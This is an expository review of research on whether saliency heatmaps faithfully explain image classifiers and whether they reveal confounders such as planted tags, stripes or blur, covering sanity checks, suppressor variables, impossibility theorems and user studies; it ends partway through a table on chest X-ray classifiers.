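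In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying by the pixel's value makes the picture appear in the map, because a black pixel scores zero whatever its gradient. A display that shows only the size of the scores therefore discards the signs, which are the part that depends on the classifier.

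A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradients unaltered does respond to randomised weights, so altering the gradients seems to be why other methods fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues, however, that the test results depend on the data. If a picture shows a single object on a plain background, a map will almost inevitably highlight it. The study therefore combined several objects in each picture and let only one of them determine the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, and the tests gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

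I expect both findings to hold, because the heatmaps from guided backpropagation could depend on training for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In any case, passing the test is only a minimal requirement.

 The plain gradient passes every version of these tests and still raises false alarms of another kind.

### Gradients that leak from other pictures

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which the right heatmap is known. Each image stacks two 28-by-28-pixel blocks in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other always holds the same square with lines through it.

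The researchers trained networks that classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly. When they blanked out the square, the predictions stayed the same on almost every picture, so the networks did not rely on it. The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks, for a ResNet-18 and for a simpler network without convolutions.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. To test this explanation, they trained networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The maps for those networks highlighted the digit and not the square. This makes sense because a gradient measures how sensitive the network is to changes in the picture. A network that has to recognise a digit in either position must be sensitive to changes in both, even when one of them holds nothing it uses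 in that picture.

They also proved a version of the result for simplified data, in which each example consists of several blocks and the signal that determines the label sits in one block chosen at random from the first half. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that an optimal classifier exists whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could have been, and zero in the blocks where it never appears. In a simulation with ten numbers per example and the signal among the first five, trained networks reached 100% accuracy and had equal gradients on all five.

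The position of the bird also varies between photographs. A gradient map could therefore highlight the water beside a gull because other gulls were in that spot in the training pictures, and an auditor might conclude that the classifier relies on water. This error should not affect a watermark in a corner where no bird ever appears, at least if real networks behave like the simplified one.

In a test on real photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each picture by gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. On two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the networks were trained on less than 40% of each picture. On photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels gave better accuracy, as they should. This evidence is weaker than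 the evidence from BlockMNIST, because a new network can learn from pixels that the original one did not use.

Gradient maps worked much better for networks with adversarial training, which learn from pictures altered slightly to fool them. On BlockMNIST, the maps highlighted only the digit, and on the photo datasets, the pixels they ranked highest were the more useful ones. But adversarial training produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing one.

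### Pictures unlike anything in training

LIME and SHAP make large changes to the picture, so they avoid the problem of tiny changes. But a photograph with half its regions blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the missing regions mattered.

Shah and colleagues retrained their networks for this reason. Without retraining, they found the same overall trend, but the results varied more between types of network, particularly when few pixels remained visible. The problem therefore seems worst when most of the picture is missing, as it is in many of the sets that SHAP averages over. The same objection applies to intervention tests, so it is better to paste a mallard onto a real forest than to paint its lake black.

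Filling each gap with something realistic, given the regions that are still visible, makes heatmaps more misleading when there are confounders. Suppose a bird feature *x*₁ and a water feature *x*₂ always have the same value in the training data, with an average of 0, and the classifier's score is simply *x*₁. In one picture, both equal 4. If only the water is visible, the realistic guess for the bird is also 4, so *v* = 4. SHAP then gives the water ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2, half of the total score, even though swapping the water would not change the score.

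If SHAP instead fills in the bird without regard to the water, the water correctly gets 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which realistic filling gave large scores to completely irrelevant features. So SHAP must either test the classifier on unnatural pictures or give scores to features that merely accompany the ones the classifier uses, as confounders do by definition.

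### A background that cancels out the lighting

In all these cases the heatmap is wrong about the classifier. Researchers disagree about whether the next example is an error at all.

Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let *d* be the brightness of the lighting, which has nothing to do with the label. The camera records an object pixel *x*₁ = *y* + *d* and a background pixel *x*₂ = *d*. The background pixel records only the lighting, so a classifier can subtract it from the object pixel to get *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *y*, which is always right. If *d* follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of *x*₁ alone gives the right label only about 63% of the time. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable, because it has no statistical link to the label but helps to cancel noise in another feature.

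Take a picture with *y* = 1 and *d* = 3. Then *x*₁ = 4, *x*₂ = 3 and *f* = 1, and the methods give these scores:

| Method | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients (black baseline), LRP, LIME | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, gaps filled without regard to the other pixel | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, gaps filled realistically | 0.71 | 0.29 |

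Every method gives the background a score, and most give it a large one. Blanking *x*₂ changes *f* from 1 to 4, and swapping in the background of a brighter picture, with *d* = 6, changes *f* to −2 and flips the label, so the classifier relies on the background pixel. But if the lighting changes over the whole scene, both pixels change together and *f* stays at 1. A single score of −3 can't show both that the classifier relies on the pixel and that it is unaffected by the lighting the pixel records.

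In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) build on an example from Haufe and colleagues (2014). They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, the −3 is an error. They generalized the example by letting the correlation between the noise in the two features vary, and derived the scores mathematically. Whenever the noise was correlated, the suppressor got a nonzero score from both the gradient and pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much the predictions worsen. Researchers often use pixel flipping to check whether heatmaps are faithful, so these checks would give a heatmap a better score for highlighting a suppressor.

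People can draw the wrong conclusions from importance scores. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that is equally common in both. A good classifier would use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who saw that sex was important might conclude that it affects the risk of disease, or that the classifier was untrustworthy. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can change the classifier's output without affecting the real-world outcome, so these scores can't answer causal questions.

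By contrast, under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation's faithfulness depends only on whether it matches what the model computes. This classifier computes *x*₁ − *x*₂. A heatmap that left out the background would hide that cropping the picture breaks the classifier. On this view the score is correct, and the mistake is to read "the classifier uses this" as "this is related to the class". Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that maps of influence can be useful for debugging, but reply that the two pixels are correlated and can't vary independently in real data, so changing one alone reveals little about how the classifier behaves in normal use.

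For finding confounders, the defenders of faithfulness seem to have the better argument, because the question is what the classifier relies on. By that standard, a heatmap is correct to highlight a suppressor, since the classifier uses it. An auditor may still see a highlighted background and wrongly assume that the classifier has learned a confounder. Auditors can't tell the two apart from the heatmap, but they can from the training data, because only a confounder predicts the label by itself.

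The activation pattern, the alternative the critics prefer, can also highlight pixels the classifier does not use. This method, from Haufe and colleagues, scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output. In the lighting example it gives the object 1 and the background 0, as the critics want. But if a classifier looked only at the bird in Waterbirds, its output would still covary with the water, so the activation pattern would highlight the water too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are associated with the label and also influence the model. That rule would exclude the suppressor and the unused water, but would keep a confounder that the classifier relies on.

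### Benchmarks with suppressors

To measure how much suppressors matter, Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that determined the label was two blobs, in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label appeared in the upper left and upper right, and random noise covered the whole picture. Because the signal and distractor overlapped in the upper left, a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor there. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers that were nearly perfect at the highest strength.

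Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a pixel related to the label above an unrelated one, where guessing gives 0.5. LIME and two methods based on shuffling pixel values levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the activation pattern came close to a perfect 1. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the upper right, which held only the distractor, more importance than the lower left, which held only the signal.

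The ranking of methods depends largely on how the benchmark defines a right answer. It counts a pixel as important if the pixel is associated with the label, which is almost exactly what the activation pattern estimates. LIME may still have described the classifier accurately despite its low score. The experiment does show that people can't rely on most heatmaps to show where the label-related information is.

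Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to harder problems. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- telling a T in one fixed place from an L in another, with the shape added to the background
- the same task with the shape multiplied into the background
- telling T from L when the shape can move and rotate
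- judging whether a T and an L in the same picture are both bright or both dark, or differ

Each task came with three backgrounds (plain noise, smoothed noise and real photographs), making 12 datasets of 40,000 pictures each. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so pixels next to a shape carry information about the noise underneath it and can act as suppressors. The researchers trained up to three kinds of network on each dataset, required at least 80% accuracy, and compared 16 heatmap methods with four baselines that do not use the classifier: two edge filters, random numbers and the picture itself.

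In most cases, the heatmaps matched the shapes less well on smoothed noise than on plain noise. No method was best overall. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter performed better than nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on the task with two shapes, even though the networks were at least 99.5% accurate on those tasks. Methods derived from the activation pattern, which had performed best on the linear benchmark, did worse once the shapes could move.

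It is unclear how many of these errors are strictly false alarms, because Clark and colleagues did not edit the backgrounds to check whether the networks relied on them. If a network did use the surrounding noise to clean up the shape, the benchmark penalised heatmaps for correctly highlighting that noise. They also tuned the strength of the shapes separately for each background. For the moving shapes, the shape's share of the mixture was 0.575 on plain noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise, so some of the drop may come from fainter shapes. They note that the moving shapes stood out far more than objects usually do in photographs, which probably helped the edge filter.

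The same group's *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) combines these datasets in a public testing platform and adds brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions inserted. The classifier must tell round lesions from irregular ones, and the surrounding brain tissue can act as a suppressor. *EXACT* states that models would ideally learn only the label-related patterns but in practice also use suppressors. Its evidence for this is the heatmaps themselves, which is circular because the platform is meant to test heatmaps.

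### The limits of any single score

Better engineering might remove some of these faults, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can't offer a general guarantee. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

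The theorem concerns how the classifier responds when one feature changes within a small range around its present value. For any two behaviours the classifier might show in that range, such as its output staying flat or rising, someone who sees only the feature's score can't be sure of telling them apart better than by guessing. In the worst case, the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to no more than 1, the total a coin flip achieves.

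There are two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside a small range around that value, as a black image normally does. The second is that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear functions outside it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

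A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Completeness forces the feature's score to equal *S*(*x*) − *S*(*b*). A classifier can be flat around *x* and still have any value at the distant baseline *b*. If the difference is 5, the feature gets a score of 5 even though small changes to it do nothing. Another classifier can be steep around *x* but have the same value at *b* as at *x*, so the feature gets 0. If the question is about small changes, the 5 is a false alarm and the 0 is a miss, but both scores are correct if the question is what happens when the feature goes all the way to the baseline.

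The result has exceptions, since these methods describe linear classifiers correctly and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. It is also a worst-case result, which leaves open whether the methods fail on classifiers produced by ordinary training. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three standard image datasets and tested whether the methods could identify the pixels that had an unusually large effect on the output when changed by up to 10% of their range. SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient and LIME all performed close to guessing. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image test used single pixels, whereas people read heatmaps by region, so it may make heatmaps look worse than they are in practice.

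They advise deciding on the exact question and then querying the classifier directly. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and an auditor wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the classifier's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can replace all of it and compare the two outputs, which takes only two queries.

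*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, roughly that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof needs only the fact that retraining a classifier can produce an equally good model that ranks two correlated features in the opposite order. Any ranking that orders those two features and stays the same after retraining is therefore wrong about at least one of the models.

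Because birds and water tend to appear together, two classifiers trained on the same pictures may score equally well while one relies more on the bird and the other more on the lake. If the heatmap moves from the bird to the lake after retraining, it may accurately reflect a change in the classifier. Averaging the heatmaps of several classifiers would give a more stable result, but the average might not describe the classifier in use.

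## How well do heatmaps reveal a confounder nobody was told about?

A missed confounder is harder to catch than a false alarm because it leaves an auditor nothing to check. Heatmaps did expose a confounder nobody suspected in the horse pictures, a source tag, but one success doesn't show how many confounders they miss. To measure that, researchers have to plant a confounder, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then test whether someone unaware of it would notice it from the heatmaps.

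### Why heatmaps miss confounders

Some confounders have no location. Suppose the waterbird photographs are a little brighter than the landbird ones, and a classifier's score for "waterbird" is simply the average brightness of the *N* pixels:

*S*(*x*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_N) / *N*

Suppose a classifier's output is the mean brightness of an image's *N* pixels. The gradient is 1/*N* at every pixel, so the gradient map is one flat colour. Gradient times input gives pixel *j*, with brightness *x*ⱼ, a score of *x*ⱼ/*N*, so its map reproduces the photograph. If the photograph shows a white gull on dark water, the gull is the brightest thing in the map, and the classifier seems to rely on the bird. Sharpness, contrast and the type of X-ray scanner cause similar problems because they affect pixels all over the picture.

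Other confounders are part of the object, such as the white colour of a gull's breast. The heatmap then highlights the right place but doesn't show that the classifier relied on colour rather than shape.

Heatmaps can also hide a confounder because they usually explain one class at a time. Take a classifier that computes two scores from a bird feature *b* and a water feature *w*:

*S*(waterbird) = 10*b* + *w*  and  *S*(landbird) = 10*b* − *w*

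Both maps mark the bird ten times as strongly as the water, measured by the size of the gradient. But the label depends on which score is higher, and the scores differ by 2*w*, so the bird cancels out and only the water affects the label. Rudin reproduces a real case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical and so fail to separate the two classes. She adds that researchers tend to show a heatmap only for the correct class, which keeps readers from noticing the problem.

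Nor is a score of zero proof of safety, as the theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues implies for integrated gradients and SHAP.

Finally, the auditor may happen to look only at pictures that lack the confounder. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the source tag, so someone who checked ten at random would have an 11% chance of seeing no tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that such cues also tend to change position from picture to picture, which makes a pattern harder to spot when looking at one map at a time.

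### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this question directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They had noticed that cases like the wolves in the snow made heatmaps look effective, but user studies found that people struggled to spot confounders with them. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

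The researchers used three tasks: assigning hand X-rays to one of five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted a confounder in one class, either a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the training pictures of children who had not reached puberty. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 five times each, from different random starting weights.

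An intervention test then established which classifiers relied on the confounder. If *j* is the class that carried the tag in training, the spurious score is

P( classifier answers *j* with the tag added | classifier did not answer *j* without it )

This is the share of pictures whose answer changes to *j* when the tag is added, among pictures that first received a different answer. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier confounded if this share was above 0.85, and clean if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three confounders. They left out the cases in between, so it was about as clear as possible which classifiers were confounded.

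They scored the heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look, which gives identical images a score of 1. They compared heatmaps in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known confounder | Confounded classifier's map of a picture with the confounder, against an ideal map that marks only the confounder | High |
| Unknown confounder | Confounded and clean classifiers' maps of a picture without the confounder | Low |
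| False alarm | Confounded and clean classifiers' maps of a picture with the confounder | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal | Clean classifier's map of a picture with the confounder, against the ideal map | Low |

The "unknown confounder" measure represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. If the confounded classifier's heatmaps for these images resemble a clean classifier's, the auditor cannot tell from them that anything is wrong.

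The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 copies of the picture with random noise added. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known confounder | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown confounder | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
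| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known confounder | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: unknown confounder | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the picture contained it and the classifier relied on it. Scores on the known-confounder measure ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs, and results for the stripes were similar. So an auditor who suspects a visible cue can use a heatmap to support the suspicion, as long as she picks a picture that contains the cue and asks for the map of the class associated with it.

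A user would still need an intervention test, because the clean classifiers' maps marked the tag too. For dogs, their maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81 against the ideal. With the plain gradient, the clean classifier's map matched the tag slightly better than the confounded classifier's did (0.76 against 0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best method at marking a known tag and the worst for false alarms, as one would expect from a method that largely redraws a picture's edges.

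The heatmaps seem to have failed to reveal blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues use blur to stand in for confounders such as scanner type, which they note an earlier network for detecting hip fractures relied on. They also discuss an earlier experiment with planted features, in which heatmaps were likewise ineffective for cues that people can't see. The exact scores for blur are uncertain, however, because the appendix has a second set for the hand X-rays, under different names, for what seems to be the same comparison with the ideal map. Those scores range from 0.49 to 0.92, far above the 0.13 to 0.21 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

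### Did the maps really give no warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal a tag or stripe that the auditor doesn't know about. Their similarity scores support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the confounded and clean classifiers were alike even on pictures without the tag (0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks). On the same kind of pictures, the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42. The paper's rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, so nearly all of these maps looked quite different from a clean classifier's. Taken at face value, these low scores are what one would hope to see from a method that does warn the auditor.

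But the engineer with the knee classifier has only one network, so she can't compare its maps with those of a clean one. She would have to notice that they look odd by themselves. A confounded network's maps might also differ from a clean network's for reasons unrelated to the tag, because two clean networks trained from different starting weights can produce different maps too. The similarity between two clean networks is the natural baseline, but the paper's tables don't include it. Without it, a score of 0.37 could mean that the tag changed the maps a great deal or hardly at all.

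The blur results give another reason to distrust the measure. With these three methods, the unknown-confounder scores on hand X-rays were lower for blur than for the tag. If a low score meant that an auditor would be warned, blur would be easier to discover by accident than the tag. That seems unlikely, because the maps barely marked blur even when it was there. I think the result is inconclusive for these three methods, because the similarity scores don't rule out a warning in the maps but also don't show that a person could have used one.

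### What people did with the maps

The user study in the same paper is better evidence on that last point. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue.

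Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influence-function rankings, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures, such as "floppy ears" or "hospital tag". Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the result for a given test picture. The table gives the median ratings.

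| | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Confounded, not told | Confounded, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led the uninformed participants to reject the confounded classifier. Among those who knew to look for a spurious cue, heatmap users gave it a neutral median rating of 3, and only TCAV users rejected it. TCAV had an advantage here, because someone has to define the concept it tests beforehand. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, they could not tell a confounded classifier from a clean one.

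The heatmaps made uninformed users at most a bit more hesitant about the confounded classifier. These users gave the clean classifier a median rating of 4 and the confounded one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower rating as statistically significant. However, informed participants without explanations rated the confounded classifier a point higher than the clean one, so a one-point gap between medians is weak evidence.

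This is a much less encouraging result than the wolf study, where two telling errors had already pointed the students towards the snow.

Heatmaps that leave out the important cue may even do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 online participants had to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. One scenario used a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves. To check whether explanations help merely by making people pay attention, the researchers gave some participants uninformative ones. Those participants predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who got no explanation. A heatmap that misses the confounder may still be informative about other things, but this result makes it hard to argue that a bad heatmap is harmless.

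### A trained detector in place of the auditor

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting first to the similarity scores. To test the scores, they made artificial heatmaps for simple pictures of shapes with a planted stripe. The ideal maps marked the stripe for a confounded classifier and the shape for a clean one, while the random maps were pure noise.

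| | Known confounder (high is good) | Unknown confounder (low is good) | False alarm (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal heatmaps | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random heatmaps | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

A measure that gives noise 0.965 for finding the confounder is clearly not much use, at least on these pictures. Oddly, Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images score below 0.001. The formula for SSIM suggests how both could be true. Within a small window, two images with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂ get

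SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + *c*)(2σ₁₂ + *d*) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *c*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *d*)]

where *c* and *d* are small constants that prevent division by zero. If the values in both maps are tiny, the constants swamp everything else and the score approaches 1 whatever the maps show. If the values are large, unrelated maps score near 0. The same pair of heatmaps can therefore look alike or different depending on how the researchers scaled them, and a cut-off such as "0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity" doesn't carry over from one study to another.

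Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a detector. They trained a second classifier to look at a heatmap and decide whether it came from a confounded or a clean network, and they used its accuracy on networks it had never seen as the measure. If it does no better than 50%, the heatmaps probably contain no usable information about the confounder. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal detector, the average error, measured in bits, would be

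loss = 1 − *D*(confounded maps, clean maps)

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two kinds of map have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. In practice their detectors were too far from ideal to estimate the loss well, so they reported plain accuracy.

The confounders were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise, which covers the whole picture and so has no particular location. Each was tested with 100 confounded and 100 clean networks trained on computer-generated shapes. The detector learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on those of the other 30. The table gives its accuracy with integrated gradients on two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The "unrelated" columns cover only pictures without the confounder, from classes that never had it in training.

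| | dSprites, all | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

So the heatmaps contained information about the confounder, even when it had no location and even on pictures where there was nothing to mark. This supports the view that the low similarity scores in the earlier paper may have reflected a real difference. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the confounder in the maps of unrelated pictures, and suggest that researchers look for ways to make that information visible.

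I think the subtitle of their paper overreaches in saying that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations. They trained the detector on the heatmaps of 140 networks, each labelled as confounded or clean with respect to the same square or stripe it would later have to detect. Nobody can assemble such a training set for a confounder they haven't thought of. A detector trained on squares might also recognise stripes or blur, which would be a much more useful finding, but the published results cover only detectors tested on the confounder they were trained to find.

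It is also unclear what the detector picks up. On unrelated pictures, the ideal heatmaps for a confounded and a clean classifier are the same, so the detector scored only 49% with them. With real heatmaps it scored up to 100%, so it must have used something other than the confounder's location. For instance, networks that learn an easy shortcut may have weaker or smoother gradients in general. That could be a useful sign of confounding, but it could also come from incidental differences in how the two groups of networks were trained.

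### Better classifiers with worse maps

Many researchers use heatmaps more loosely, checking that the map covers the anatomy a doctor would look at rather than searching for a particular confounder. They take such coverage as a sign that the classifier will work elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started with this assumption in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* but came to doubt it.

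The first dataset consists of simple pictures with one or two crosses placed anywhere, and the classifier has to predict how many there are. In the 500 training pictures, a small box also appears in the lower left corner if there is one cross and in the lower right if there are two. The test pictures reverse the corners, so a classifier that relies on the box gets every answer wrong. An ordinary ResNet-18 quickly learned to rely on the box, and its test AUC fell to 0. Its heatmaps correctly marked the box.

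Viviano and colleagues trained another network on pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so that no box was visible during training. It classified the unaltered test pictures well, but its heatmaps still marked the box. An auditor who saw the maps of both networks would have reason to suspect both, though only one was confounded. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the network learned its filters from the crosses and that these filters also respond to similar shapes elsewhere. The box may therefore have had a small effect on the score, in which case the map was right about the network's sensitivity. It was still a false alarm about confounding, because the network's answers did not follow the box when the box switched corners.

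The more realistic tests used chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of them. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training X-rays were taken from the same direction (either front to back or back to front). The test sets reversed these patterns. Both tasks had masks marking where the network should look. For pneumonia, these were boxes around the signs of disease. For the heart, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two sources differed visibly.

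They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, as with the crosses.
- ActDiff shows the network both the shuffled and the full picture, and penalises any difference in its internal response.
- Adversarial training has the same aim, but a second network tries to tell the two responses apart.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
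- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the sum of the two classes' log probabilities.

"Overlap" in the table is the area shared by the mask and the highest-scoring pixels of the gradient map, divided by the area that either covers. All figures are averages over ten networks.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
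|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, although the heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the signs of disease than without it. GradMask had the best-placed heatmaps but did no better than chance. On the heart X-rays, the masked networks had the highest AUC but below-average overlap. Across individual networks, better-placed heatmaps were associated with better performance on the crosses, but not on either set of X-rays. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* also found almost no relation in its Waterbirds experiment.

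Confounding did affect the heatmaps, though. Viviano and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on balanced data, in which neither the source nor the direction predicted the disease. Overlap was then 0.48 instead of 0.40 for the heart and 0.17 instead of 0.10 for pneumonia, and the other two heatmap methods showed the same shift. The effect is real, but an auditor would have trouble using it, because she doesn't have a network trained on balanced data and so wouldn't know that an overlap of 0.40 is low.

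The penalties also complicate the comparison, because a method such as GradMask trains the network directly to produce good-looking gradients. When it succeeds, the gradient map is no longer independent evidence about the network. This is a problem for anyone using heatmaps both to fix a classifier and to check the fix, but it is less relevant to networks with ordinary training. The masks may also have failed to remove a confounder. For example, differences in contrast between two hospitals affect the heart as much as the edges of the picture, so a network could look only at the heart and still identify the hospital. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their samples were small and their reversals extreme.

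### Newer networks

Nearly all of these experiments used convolutional networks designed in 2015 or earlier. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, so even in early layers a patch's internal values can reflect distant parts of the picture. This might make heatmaps less reliable.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, both convolutional and transformer-based. Methods that did well on convolutional networks often did badly on transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives seemed to locate objects well on most networks when scored against rectangular boxes, but scoring against the object's exact outline showed that much of this success came from the lenient measure. The benchmark doesn't include planted confounders,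 but its results mean that the ranking from the tag experiment, with guided backpropagation ahead on known confounders, may not hold for a transformer.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) comes closest to repeating the X-ray experiments on newer networks. The researchers trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in these tests. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, and the researchers tested whether the heatmap could help pick out the wrong ones.

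For each heatmap they computed

*E* = (share of the heatmap's total score that falls on the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers)

A map spread evenly over the picture has *E* = 1, and a higher value means the map concentrates on the chest. They then measured how well *E* separates correct findings from wrong ones, on the usual scale where guessing gives 0.5.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
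|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, heatmap on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| ViT-B/16, heatmap on the chest | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |

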